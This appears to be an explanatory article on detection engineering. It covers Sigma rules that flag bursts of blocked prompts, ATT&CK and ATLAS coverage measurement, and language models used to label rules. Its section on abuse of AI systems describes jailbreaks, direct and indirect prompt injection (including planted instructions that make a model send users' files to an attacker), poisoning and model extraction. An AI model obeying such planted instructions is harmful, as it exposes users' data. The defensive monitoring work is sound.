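# Measuring coverage and blind spots of detection rules for AI system abuse

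## Detection rules and the abuse of AI systems

A detection rule is a written condition that raises an alert when a logged event, or a group of events, satisfies it. The events come from telemetry, the records that computer systems produce about their own activity, such as logins, program starts, and requests that a server accepted or refused. Alerts go to a security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates them. Companies have long defended office networks and servers this way, and writing, testing and maintaining the rules has become a discipline called detection engineering.

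Products built on language models create new events to log and new ways to do harm. A customer-service chatbot uses text from strangers and documents that others wrote, and it may be able to change an order or send an email. Security teams commonly report how many known attack techniques their detection rules cover. For an AI system, how useful this count is depends on what a rule can match, who holds the logs, and which kinds of abuse the list of techniques includes.

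### A rule written out

Log systems use different query languages, so a rule written for one won't work in another. Sigma is an open text format meant to solve this problem. An author writes a rule once, and a converter translates it into the query language of each team's system. SigmaHQ, the community project behind the format, shares more than 3,000 free rules. RSigma's *Core Concepts*, the introduction to a program that runs Sigma rules, lists four parts of a rule: a log source, which identifies where the events come from; one or more selections, which match values in event fields; a condition, which combines the selections; and metadata, such as a title and severity level.

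Most rules match one event at a time. This would work poorly for blocked prompts, because a harmless question about medication can trigger a content filter. A series of blocked prompts from one source is more suspicious, and Sigma can detect it with correlation rules, which count or order the matches of simpler rules. The rule below raises an alert when a filter blocks ten or more prompts from one API key (the secret string that identifies a program's account to a service) within ten minutes. It adapts an example in SigmaHQ's *Sigma Correlation Rules Specification* (2024) that counts ten failed logins by one user in ten minutes.

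```yaml
title: Many blocked prompts from one API key
correlation:
    type: event_count
    rules:
        - blocked_prompt
    group-by:
        - api_key_id
    timespan: 10m
    condition:
        gte: 10
falsepositives:
    - Staff testing the content filter
level: medium
---
title: Single blocked prompt
name: blocked_prompt
logsource:
    product: llm_gateway
    service: requests
detection:
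    selection:
        action: blocked
    condition: selection
```

The lower half matches each event in the gateway's request log whose `action` field is `blocked`. It raises no alerts on its own, because by default Sigma converts only the correlation rule. The upper half counts those matches separately for each value of `api_key_id`, and `gte: 10` means "greater than or equal to ten". The names `llm_gateway`, `api_key_id` and `action` are specific to this example, and a real team would use the names its own software writes. The number ten comes from the login example and wasn't chosen for blocked prompts. A team with a filter that often blocks harmless prompts would want a higher number.

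### From a request to an analyst

Suppose a travel company runs a booking assistant on a model rented from a provider. At 14:02 a program using the API key `partner-17` sends a prompt telling the assistant to ignore its instructions. The company's gateway, a program that all its model requests pass through, blocks the prompt with a filter and records the time, the key and the value `blocked`. Depending on its configuration, the gateway may also store the text of the prompt.

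The record must then reach the system that runs the rules. Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024), an article from the makers of an incident-response tool, describes the usual route for Windows logs: an agent on the machine parses the log, renames the fields to fit a common scheme and forwards the events to a central store, where the queries run. Information can be lost along the way. If the gateway writes `denied` where the rule expects `blocked`, the rule matches nothing, and no error message appears. The article identifies a rule in SigmaHQ's own repository that refers to two fields missing from the log it searches. It also notes that one Windows event records the command line of a new process only if an administrator has turned that setting on. A rule that depends on a missing field stays in the collection and is still included in the rule count.

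In the travel company's case the names match and the rule runs. The prompt at 14:02 is the tenth from `partner-17` since 13:55, so the rule should raise an alert. But SigmaHQ warns that some log systems apply a time span only within fixed blocks of clock time, which can cause them to miss attacks. If seven of the ten prompts came before 14:00 and three after, a system using ten-minute blocks counted from the hour would count seven, then three, and raise no alert.

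An alert from this type of rule contains little information. RSigma's sample record has the title, the grouping value, the count and the time span, with an empty field where the underlying events could go. Elastic's *Threshold rules*, part of the documentation for a widely used log-search product, describes the same counting method. Elastic explains in an older version of its documentation that the alert includes only the fields used for grouping, since other fields can vary from one counted event to the next.

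The analyst first sees "partner-17", "10" and "ten minutes". These could come from an attacker working through a list of tricks, or from a business partner whose own customers write abusive messages. To find out which, the analyst has to check the gateway's records. If the records include the filter's decision but not the prompt, the quickest remaining test may be to call the partner.

### True alarms, false alarms and missed attacks

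An alert is a true alarm if it flags a real attack and a false alarm if it flags harmless activity. An attack that raises no alert is a missed attack. False alarms often come from tools that both attackers and honest staff use. An example from Velociraptor is PsExec, a program for running commands on another computer, which system administrators in some companies use every day.

Recall and precision summarise how a rule performs. Recall is the share of real attacks that raise an alert, and precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks.

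An example log contains one hundred events, each a ten-minute burst of activity by one API key. Ten are attacks in which someone tries to get around the assistant's restrictions, and ninety are ordinary use. The rule above raises twelve alerts, eight for attacks and four for ordinary use. It misses two attackers. One sent nine blocked prompts and gave up. The other got past the filter on the first attempt, so had no blocked prompts. Lowering the threshold to five changes the result as follows.

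| Threshold | Alerts | True alarms | False alarms | Missed attacks | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 blocked prompts | 12 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 80% | 67% |
| 5 blocked prompts | 24 | 9 | 15 | 1 | 90% | 38% |

The lower threshold catches the attacker who gave up after nine refusals, but it also raises eleven more false alarms. No threshold catches the attacker whose first prompt worked, because the rule counts the filter's refusals and there were none. The rule is therefore least likely to detect the most successful attackers.

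The SOC can measure precision by investigating the twelve alerts and finding that eight are real. Measuring recall is harder because it requires knowing about the two missed attacks, which are among eighty-eight events that nobody has a reason to open. The rule's precision would also usually be lower in live logs, where attacks are usually much rarer than one event in ten. Alerts can quickly overwhelm analysts. When Velociraptor ran about 4,200 rules over the logs of one computer, with the noisy ones deliberately left on, it got more than 60,000 matches.

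### Three kinds of abuse

The one hundred events contained only one type of attack, but abuse of AI systems takes three forms, which leave different traces. Someone can attack the system itself, steal access to it, or use a working model for harm through a legitimate account.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an official vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. It published a draft of the new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. According to NIST (2026), it concentrates on agentic systems, in which a model chooses and carries out actions, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. The draft uses "SI", for Super Intelligence,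 where earlier editions used "AI". The definitions that follow come from the previous edition, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

In a direct prompting attack, the system's primary user sends it crafted text. The attack is a jailbreak if the aim is to get around restrictions on the model's output, and a direct prompt injection if the text competes with more trusted instructions, such as those the application's designer wrote. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a document, web page or other resource that the model will process. This works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The victim is often the user. For example, researchers have found injections that make a model send the contents of a user's uploaded files to a web address the attacker controls.

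Poisoning happens earlier. The attacker controls part of the training data, perhaps by buying web domains listed in a public dataset and replacing their content, or offers other developers a model with a hidden flaw. Model extraction means learning a model's architecture or parameters by sending it queries. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that used this method to recover part of the internals of commercial language models, including one complete layer up to mathematical symmetries, though this is well short of a full copy.

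Someone can steal access to an AI system without any of these methods. For example, a developer at the travel company might leave an API key in public code, and a stranger might use it to run a private chatbot business. Every request would be well formed and the model would behave as designed, but the company would get the bill. This attack exploits a developer's carelessness, so the 2025 index has no class for it. The index covers adversarial machine learning, which is the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems.

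One example of harmful use is a subscriber to a writing assistant who asks for two hundred polite messages in which a bank invites its customers to confirm their card details. If the assistant simply writes them, the case falls outside what Vassilev and colleagues call misuse enablement, because they reserve that category for attackers who deliberately circumvent technical restrictions.

These categories overlap. A jailbreak used for fraud is both an attack on the system and harmful use, and the person sending it may also be using a stolen key. Even within the narrower field of attacks on models, specialists disagree on classification. Cisco, the networking and security company, separated prompt injection and jailbreaks in the first version of its taxonomy but merged them in the second because, according to its *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, the distinction was difficult to apply in practice.

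The blocked-prompt rule will catch a clumsy jailbreaker who keeps trying, but it may miss the other cases. A planted instruction that works the first time may not trigger a filter, and customers of the stranger's chatbot may ask nothing that a filter would block. The bank messages look like ordinary business writing.

### Who can see what

Vassilev and colleagues note that in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. Evidence of abuse is therefore divided among them.

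The provider that hosts a model handles the prompts and outputs of all its customers, so only the provider is in a position to notice that forty unrelated accounts are asking for the same bank message. It knows little about the travel company's users beyond the API key and whatever identifiers the company chooses to pass on, and it does not learn what happens to the text it returns. A provider that publishes its model for download cannot see how people use it.

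The company that deploys the model knows its own customers. It can also record which documents went into a prompt, which tools the assistant used and what they did. These records would expose an indirect injection. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that deployers monitor and log user activity so that they can respond to attacks, for instance by banning an account. But the company can't see traffic from customers other than its own. It can't see the training data either, so if someone poisoned the model, the company would see only odd behaviour with no visible cause.

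The company's SOC sees even less, because it can search only what other departments forward to it. Forwarding every event would take too much network capacity, storage and processing, as Velociraptor notes of Windows logs, so someone has to choose which ones to send. For an AI service, the choice is often between control-plane logs, which record logins, settings and usage, and content-plane logs, which record prompts, outputs and tool calls. Control-plane logs may reveal the stolen key through a jump in usage or an unfamiliar network address, but they will not show a planted instruction. A SOC without content-plane logs therefore has a structural blind spot, meaning abuse that no rule can detect because the evidence never reaches the SOC's logs. If the subscriber who wants bank messages deals directly with the provider, there is no deploying company or SOC in between to see anything.

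### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams use shared catalogues to describe what their rules are meant to detect. The best known is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts behaviour by tactic, the attacker's goal at one stage of an intrusion, and by technique, a way of reaching that goal. For example, repeatedly guessing passwords is the technique "brute force" (T1110), which serves the tactic of obtaining credentials. A Sigma rule can include this number as a label in its metadata, written `attack.t1110`. Software can then use these labels to calculate technique coverage, the share of catalogued techniques that appear as a label on at least one rule. The rule's author chooses the label, and the Sigma format doesn't check whether the rule detects that technique.

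MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue in the same format for attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection and jailbreaks. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) finds that both ATLAS and a rival list from the security foundation OWASP give limited treatment to a system's life cycle, to agents, and to harmful content that leads to attacks or results from them. Cisco was promoting its own framework, which is a reason to check the criticism against the catalogue. A more everyday difficulty is that the author of the travel company's rule has to decide which ATLAS techniques to write on the label, but the log records only that a filter blocked a prompt. The prompt might have been an attempted jailbreak, an attempted injection or a customer being rude.

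## Counting covered techniques on a matrix

MITRE publishes ATT&CK as a table called the matrix. Each column is a tactic, and the cells below it are the techniques that serve it. A security team can make a coverage heatmap of its own defences by colouring the cells for the techniques its rules are labelled with. Many teams do this with ATT&CK Navigator, a free web tool from MITRE.

### Colouring the cells

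The work starts with the labels. A Sigma rule that counts failed logins might have the label `attack.t1110.001`, in which the last three digits narrow brute force down to password guessing. Software collects the labels from all the rules in use, removes duplicates and colours each cell whose identifier appears. Some teams use darker shades for cells with more rules. The headline figure is then a division:

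$$\text{technique coverage} = \frac{\text{catalogued techniques with at least one labelled rule}}{\text{all catalogued techniques}}$$

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) explains that a product with "90% coverage" has at least one rule for 90% of the techniques in the matrix. A technique with one weak rule counts as much as one with a hundred good rules. The figure also leaves out implementation coverage, the share of the known ways of carrying out a technique that the rules can detect. The same calculation works for any catalogue of techniques, including ATLAS.

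### One set of rules, four percentages

The current version of ATT&CK is v20, which MITRE released on 13 October 2026. The release notes, MITRE's *Updates* (2026), list 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the matrix for company networks. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. Sub-techniques of brute force, for example, include password guessing and password spraying, in which the attacker tries one common password on many accounts.

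Suppose a team's rules have one hundred different labels between them. Forty are techniques and sixty are sub-techniques. The sixty belong to twenty-five techniques, ten of which are already among the forty. The team can now report any of these figures:

| What the team counts | Covered | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques, where a labelled sub-technique also counts for its parent | 55 | 227 | 24% |
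| Techniques with a label of their own | 40 | 227 | 18% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques, where a labelled sub-technique also counts for its parent | 115 | 706 | 16% |
| Techniques and sub-techniques with a label of their own | 100 | 706 | 14% |

All of these figures are valid. The 24% figure makes coverage look best, because a single rule for password guessing is enough to mark all of brute force as covered, including password spraying. A rule that counts failures per user would miss spraying, which produces only one or two failures per account. The 14% figure is lower, partly because it undercounts broad rules. A rule that catches several forms of brute force may have only the parent label, so it counts once. A coverage percentage means little unless the team also states how it counted.

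Counting coloured cells on the matrix can also count one technique more than once, because a technique that serves several tactics appears in several columns. Virkud and colleagues list scheduled tasks (T1053) under execution, persistence and privilege escalation, so a cell count includes that technique three times.

The total also grows. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 216 techniques in v18, the October 2025 version, and v19 had 222 in April 2026. If all 55 of the team's covered techniques kept their identifiers, its coverage fell from 25.5% to 24.2% in a year without any change to its rules. Some of the additions in v20 concern AI, so a team's coverage can fall because it doesn't yet have rules for attacks that the catalogue didn't describe the year before.

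The matrix's columns can also change. In v19, MITRE split the tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment". SigmaHQ moved its whole collection to the new labels in one batch on 29 April 2026, the day after the release. A chart of coverage by tactic that spans April 2026 therefore has different columns before and after the change. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of exceptions that build up in detection rules, counts coverage by technique identifier for this reason, as identifiers stay the same when names change.

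### What four rule sets cover

Virkud and colleagues made the most thorough independent check of coverage figures. They took the rules of three commercial products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) as they stood in October 2022 and added Sigma's public collection. They dropped rules without technique labels and, for the commercial products, rules the vendor had retired or not finished. They then counted how many of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK v11 the remaining rules covered, ignoring sub-techniques because the products seldom used them.

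| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by rules rated "high" or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% |

The last column uses each rule's own rating, which is a severity for Carbon Black, a risk score for Splunk and Elastic, and an urgency for Sigma. Because these measure different things, they can't be used to rank the products, but they show how much of the headline figure comes from rules that analysts are unlikely to look at first. One Splunk rule, for example, matches any use of `curl` or `wget`, two ordinary programs for downloading files. Splunk gave it a risk score of 1 out of 100 and a confidence score of 10, but it colours the "ingress tool transfer" (T1105) cell on the heatmap just as any other rule would.

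Rules are also concentrated on a few techniques. In each product, 10% to 13% of techniques had exactly one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for T1218, in which an attacker runs malicious code through a trusted Windows program. The three vendors favoured similar techniques. Virkud and colleagues ranked techniques by their share of each product's rules, and the rank correlation between any two products was between 0.63 and 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Together, the three products covered 138 techniques, or 72%.

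### Why cells stay empty

None of the three vendors had a rule for the remaining 53 techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's description of each one and worked out the likely reason, or in some cases several reasons.

The most common reason a technique went uncovered was that the known ways of detecting it don't work well, which applied to 21 of the 53. MITRE warned of the problem on its pages for 14 of those. For example, an attacker who looks through a company's public website for useful information (T1594) produces the same traffic as any other visitor, so a rule for it would mostly flag customers. Thirteen techniques target systems other than the computers these products watch, such as cloud servers. Eight take place outside the company altogether, for instance on social media. Nine depend on which applications the customer runs, so a vendor can't write one rule for everybody. For another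 nine, MITRE's detection advice was too vague to turn into a rule. Smaller groups involved hardware, removable drives or chains of events that a rule for single events can't follow. The researchers found no reason for two techniques.

Some of these gaps come from the product type, and a team that also collects cloud logs could fill a few of the thirteen. But to cover the 21 techniques without a workable detection method, the team would have to accept rules that raise mostly false alarms, so its coverage would go up as its alerts got worse. This is the best argument against treating 100% as a target. It also makes a low coverage figure hard to interpret, because the figure doesn't separate techniques the team neglected from those it sensibly left uncovered.

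### From detection notes to analytics

MITRE has since worked on the vague detection advice. Until v18, each technique's page had a short note. The note for T1602, collecting data from a store of device settings, suggested watching network traffic for anomalies without saying what an anomaly would look like. *From Text to Telemetry* (ipninichuck, 2025), a post on Google Cloud's security forum, describes the old notes as read by every analyst but hard for any engineer to use.

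In October 2025 MITRE replaced the notes with detection strategies and analytics. A detection strategy describes the general approach to detecting one technique, and each of its analytics gives the logic for a particular platform, as SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) reports. An analytic lists the required log sources and the values each team should set, such as a time window or threshold. For example, a strategy for brute force can include a Windows analytic and a Linux analytic, each tied to that system's login events.

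The catalogue now has 703 strategies and 1,770 analytics for company networks. The number of strategies equalled the combined number of techniques and sub-techniques in v18 and v19, and is three short of it in v20. MITRE has evidently aimed for one strategy per cell, even for techniques that are very hard to detect. The existence of a strategy is therefore not evidence that a good rule is possible, and a team that fills cells by copying analytics into its log system will still have to deal with false alarms.

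The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), a MITRE research centre, studied ambiguous techniques, in which the attacker's actions look much like ordinary work. It looked for the smallest set of log sources and fields that would still support robust detection.

### The same threat under different labels

Counting covered techniques also relies on rule authors using the labels in the same way. Virkud and colleagues tested this by searching rule descriptions for named threats, such as malware, software flaws or criminal groups, and found 191. For 37 of these, at least two of the three commercial products had rules written specifically for the threat, so their labels could be compared.

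The products agreed completely in one of the 37 cases. In 19, no two products shared a technique label. For example, the rules for FIN7, a criminal group, had 14 different technique labels: nine from Splunk, three from Elastic and two from Carbon Black.

Some disagreement is reasonable, because a group like FIN7 does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the researchers also found disagreement between rules that match the same event. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious uses of `nslookup`, a program that looks up internet addresses, except that Splunk's also matched one more option of the program. Elastic labelled its rule as communication with a computer the attacker controls (T1071), and Splunk labelled its own as the theft of data over an unusual channel (T1048). An analyst would therefore suspect a different kind of activity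 depending on the product, and the same detection would fill a cell in a different column of the heatmap.

About 15% of the commercial rules had more than one technique label, and one Splunk rule had six. That rule detects when certain system programs start PowerShell, a Windows command tool. The six labels are defensible, since the event may belong to any of several techniques, but they make one rule fill six cells on the matrix.

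Most vendors keep their rules secret, so the study covers only those the researchers could obtain. It examined rules for individual computers, not network traffic, and its method missed any rule whose description doesn't name a threat. The data is four years old, and the percentages have surely changed. The labelling problem is less likely to have gone away, because it comes from techniques whose descriptions overlap. For one Linux flaw, Carbon Black chose "abuse elevation control mechanism" and the other two chose "exploitation for privilege escalation", and both fit.

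### Language models as labellers

Labelling rules with ATT&CK techniques by hand is slow, but a language model can do it in seconds. In *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)*, Wudali, Kravchik and colleagues (2025) tested how well several models do this by comparing their labels for 360 Splunk rules with the labels that Splunk's staff had assigned. Recall is the share of Splunk's labels that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's labels that Splunk had also assigned. Neither measures anything about the alerts the rules produce.

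GPT-4-Turbo had a recall of 0.46 and a precision of 0.31 when given only a rule and asked for techniques. Splitting the job into steps raised recall to 0.75 and precision to 0.52. The model extracted the file and program names from the rule, searched the web for what they were, wrote a plain-English description of the rule, identified the kind of log involved, proposed techniques and discarded those with a low confidence score. Most of the gain came from the web search. With the plain-English description alone, recall was 0.54. The search helps because a rule may contain only the name `soaphound.exe`, and a model with no information about that program can't identify it as one attackers use to map a company's user accounts.

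About half of the labels that the best system proposed were therefore absent from Splunk's, but some of them were probably right. Wudali and colleagues describe a rule for repeated account lockouts that Splunk had labelled "valid accounts" but not "brute force", although it plainly fits both. The scoring was also strict, since a model got no credit for naming a technique where Splunk had named its sub-technique. On the other hand, the models may have seen some of the rules in training, which would raise their scores. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing rules that Splunk had created or changed since November 2024, but a rule that Splunk had only changed may have been public for years with its label.

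GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and a newer test had better results on a related task. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) gave three models reports of what malware did in a sandbox, an isolated computer for running suspicious files, and asked which techniques the evidence demonstrated. The models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.71. The researchers also converted the same activity into Windows log events and ran Sigma's rules on them. Sigma's labels matched 37 of the 254 techniques in the answer key and added 160 that were not in it, for an F1 of 0.16. Sigma may have missed some matches because of the conversion, but its labels were still a poor guide to what the malware had done. The models also named techniques without evidence and overlooked some with plain evidence. All three missed masquerading, in which malware poses as a legitimate program,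 although it appeared in the answer key for 21 reports.

Automatic labelling without review will tend to overstate coverage. If a model misses a label, another rule with the same label may still fill the cell. But a wrong label fills its cell and labelling more rules doesn't empty it, so wrong labels accumulate over several hundred rules. It's safer to use a model to look for filled cells whose only rule doesn't seem to fit the technique.

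### Coverage in working systems

Vendors' rule libraries set a rough upper limit on a company's coverage, because the company switches on only some of the rules and adds its own. CardinalOps, which sells software for finding coverage gaps, publishes yearly figures on what companies run in their SIEM (security information and event management) systems, the central stores where they collect and search logs. Its latest figures, from June 2025, cover hundreds of these systems with more than 13,000 different rules between them, according to BetaNews' *Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (2025).

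Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques* reports that, on average, enterprise SIEMs had rules for 21% of ATT&CK techniques and for four of the ten techniques attackers used most. About 13% of the rules could never fire because log sources were misconfigured or fields were missing. The logs the SIEMs already collected were enough to detect more than 90% of techniques. CardinalOps blames the gap on manual, error-prone rule writing.

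CardinalOps profits when this gap looks wide and easy to close. Cribl (2026), a log management company, announced in July that it was buying the firm and described its product as AI that finds coverage gaps and repairs broken rules. The 21% figure is believable, but the 90% figure deserves more caution because it concerns whether relevant logs exist. Logs can exist without a usable rule being possible, as the 21 techniques with no effective detection method show. The yearly trend is also weak evidence. CardinalOps reported 24% in 2023, 19% in 2024 and 21% in 2025, but its 2024 report covered little more than 3,000 rules, so the difference may come from which companies were in the sample.

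Conifers, a second vendor, assessed 14,652 detections among its own customers and found average coverage of 64%, three times CardinalOps' figure (Markovic, 2026, *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps*). It used a smaller denominator, counting only the techniques relevant to each customer's technology and likely attackers. It also included the detections built into email, cloud and other security products, which CardinalOps' count of SIEM rules leaves out. The team with 55 covered techniques would rise from 24% to 64% if it judged only 86 techniques relevant, including all 55. Counting only relevant techniques makes sense, but it lets the team choose its own denominator.

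Conifers also found that 47% of detections in the average organisation needed attention. Some had faulty logic, searched the wrong place or depended on logs that had stopped arriving. Others were duplicates or so noisy that analysts ignored them. Customers' dashboards still showed all of them as deployed. Conifers, like CardinalOps, sells the type of AI software it recommends.

### Scoring logs and rules separately

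An empty cell can mean that nobody has written a rule, or that no rule could work because the logs are missing. DeTT&CT, a free tool that began at the Dutch bank Rabobank, distinguishes these cases by giving three kinds of score.

A team using DeTT&CT assigns three kinds of scores. It rates each log source from 0 to 5 on five points: how many of its machines send the log, how many of the needed fields are filled in, how quickly events arrive, how consistent the field names are and how long the team keeps the data. The visibility score runs from 0 to 4 and measures how much of a technique the team could see in those logs. The detection score runs from −1 for no detection to 5 for excellent, with 0 for logs that the team keeps only for later investigations. DeTT&CT can then draw visibility and detection as separate heatmaps.

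Two cells that are both empty on an ordinary heatmap can need different work. If a cell has a DeTT&CT visibility score of 3 and a detection score of −1, the team already has the logs and can write a rule now. If its visibility score is 0, the team has to collect new logs before a rule would be useful. *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) groups DeTT&CT with commercial products whose coverage can't go beyond the rules already written. This is a fair criticism of the detection score, but the visibility score doesn't depend on rules. The main weakness is that people assign the scores by hand, and the scores go out of date when a log source changes.

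### A shared vocabulary and a bingo card

The matrix is a flawed measure, but it works well as a common language. Anthropic used it to describe the activity of 832 accounts it banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. A SOC can compare such a list of techniques with its own heatmap and see where the two don't overlap, without translating terms. The matrix also helps a team find rules for an empty cell. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Defenses in Summary* points to a MITRE chart that shows, for each technique, whether Sigma, Elastic, Splunk or MITRE's own collection has a rule.

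Filled cells become misleading when they are counted as a score. MITRE's guidance tells users not to shout "Bingo" when they have covered a technique, and warns that detecting one method of carrying it out isn't enough. The staff Virkud and colleagues interviewed said the most common misconception was that ATT&CK lists every attack. MITRE adds only behaviour it has verified, so new methods appear late. One staff member saw no harm in vendors labelling the same threat differently. That seems right when the labels are used to explain an incident, because each may tell the analyst something useful.

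But buyers do use coverage as a score. Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their advertising, and 12 of those cited results from MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations, which test products against staged attacks. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers chose products based on advertised coverage and took 90% coverage to mean 90% secure.

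## Measuring how much of a technique a rule detects

On 10 September 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense released a method for measuring implementation coverage, which heatmaps leave out. The method, described in *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), is the latest stage of Summiting the Pyramid, a project the centre launched in 2023 to measure how easily attackers can avoid a rule.

### Eight ways to schedule a task

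The method counts implementations, which Feffer defines as behaviourally distinct ways of executing a technique. Two implementations differ in the steps the attacker takes or in how those steps interact with the system. If two criminal groups run the same command with different file names, they are using the same implementation.

Scheduled tasks (T1053.005) are the centre's main example. Windows can start a program at a set time, and attackers use this to keep malware running. An attacker can create the task with PowerShell, the Windows program `schtasks.exe`, or an XML file that defines the task, or by writing it directly into the Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. These methods can create the same task but leave different traces in the logs, so a rule that searches for `schtasks.exe` among newly started programs will miss a Registry edit.

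Counting implementations turns implementation coverage into a fraction:

$$\text{implementation coverage} = \frac{\text{known implementations that the rules can detect}}{\text{all known implementations}}$$

If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, the score is 2/8. A technique can have many rules and still score low. Carbon Black's 142 rules for T1218 might detect most of the ways to carry it out, or nearly all of them might detect the same few.

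The fraction gives every implementation equal weight. If attackers use two of the eight implementations in almost all real intrusions, a team that detects only those two scores 25% but detects the technique in almost all of them. The list of undetected implementations is therefore more useful than the score, because the team can check which of them its likely attackers use.

One rule can detect several implementations of a technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Example Mappings* looks at attackers who create a scheduled task on another computer over the network. The command-line tool and the graphical tool both send the same request to the other computer's task scheduler, so a rule that matches the request detects both. Windows encrypts the details of the request but not the part that names the operation, so a rule can match that part.

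PowerShell sends its request through Windows Remote Management, a general service for administering computers remotely. A rule can match this traffic reliably, but the unencrypted part shows only that somebody is managing the computer, not whether they are creating a task. It's debatable whether such a rule detects the PowerShell implementation. Feffer counts implementations that a rule can "meaningfully observe", which leaves some room for judgement.

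### Robustness and signal precision

A rule can cover an implementation and still be easy to avoid, or it can be hard to avoid but raise mostly false alarms. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) scores each signal separately for these two problems. For activity on a computer, it defines five levels of robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal.

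| Level | What the rule depends on | What the attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value that changes easily, such as a file's hash | Change the value |
| 2 | A feature of a tool the attacker brings | Modify or replace the tool |
| 3 | A feature of a tool already on the computer | Use a different tool |
| 4 | Behaviour that some implementations need | Switch to a substantially different implementation |
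| 5 | Behaviour that every implementation needs | Give up the technique |

The score also depends on which part of the system produces the event. Attackers can more easily tamper with events from an ordinary application than with events from the kernel, the core of the operating system.

The second score, which MITRE calls "precision", rates how well a signal separates malicious behaviour from ordinary activity. "Signal precision" is a clearer name, because the score doesn't measure the share of a team's alerts that are real attacks.

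A rule that matches the hash of a known attack tool scores high on signal precision and low on robustness. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so legitimate software almost never triggers the rule. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* points out that an attacker can get a new hash by recompiling the tool with a one-byte difference.

A rule that raises an alert for every new scheduled task relies on Windows event 4698, which records task creation. An attacker can't avoid this event just by renaming a file or using a different program. But ordinary software also creates tasks, for instance to check for updates, so most alerts would be false alarms.

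Even this rule may have a gap. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Suspicious Scheduled Task Creation and Execution on Windows* (2025) lists event 4698 as a log source and describes tasks created through the scheduler, PowerShell and similar interfaces. Its description doesn't mention direct Registry edits, which bypass those interfaces and may not produce the event. Listing the ways to implement a technique can show that a rule misses some of them, even when it seems to depend on behaviour they all need.

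*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) recommends that a team start with signals that appear however an attacker carries out the technique, then pick the ones most specific to attacks, giving priority to robustness over accuracy. The team should add exclusions last to reduce false alarms, using fields that an attacker can't easily change. If a team excludes every task called "Updater", for example, an attacker can give a malicious task that name.

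### The Detection Coverage Calculator

The centre has automated the scoring in a program called the Detection Coverage Calculator. Three of its four parts are reference data, and the fourth reads a team's rules.

1. **The implementation catalogue** lists the known ways to carry out each technique, with their steps and system interactions. The centre built it from ATT&CK's descriptions and examples and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests. All entries use the same terms for interactions.
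2. **The sensor mappings** link each interaction to the log events and fields that record it. They cover two sources: the Windows Security log, and Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records activity on a computer in more detail.
3. **The scoring dictionary** holds a standard robustness score and signal precision score for each log source and field, so analysts don't have to rate every signal by hand.
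4. **The parser** reads Sigma rules from a folder or a GitHub repository and extracts their logic, the logs they need and their ATT&CK labels.

Suppose a team gives the calculator a rule that matches a new process called `schtasks.exe` with `/create` in its command line. The parser extracts the program name, the command line and the label T1053.005. The dictionary supplies scores for the two fields, and the command line should get a low robustness score because the attacker types it. The sensor mappings link the fields to an interaction, the start of a process. The calculator can then find the scheduled-task implementations that include this interaction, but it also has to consider the rule's values, because an attacker who uses PowerShell starts a process other than `schtasks.exe`. The results go into a spreadsheet.

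The calculator works from rule files, so a rule that never fires because its logs are missing can get the same score as a working one. The dictionary's scores are the same for every company, even though a new scheduled task is routine on an office laptop and might be very suspicious on a server that hasn't changed for a year. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions*, written for the project's earlier versions, defines precision as a fraction of the events a rule matches, which a team would have to measure on its own logs. The dictionary replaces this measurement with a general estimate, which is quicker but less accurate.

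### Where language models do the work

The centre used a language model to turn the text of ATT&CK and Atomic Red Team into catalogue entries. A model might list one implementation twice under different descriptions, merge two that leave different traces, miss one, or invent one. Each mistake changes the denominator. A team that detects two of eight listed implementations scores 25%. If two of the six it doesn't detect are the same, its score should be 2/7, or 29%. If the model missed four implementations that no rule detects, the score should be 2/12, or 17%. Feffer gives no error rate for this step. Two teams that use the same catalogue share its mistakes, so a comparison between them is somewhat more reliable than either team's percentage.

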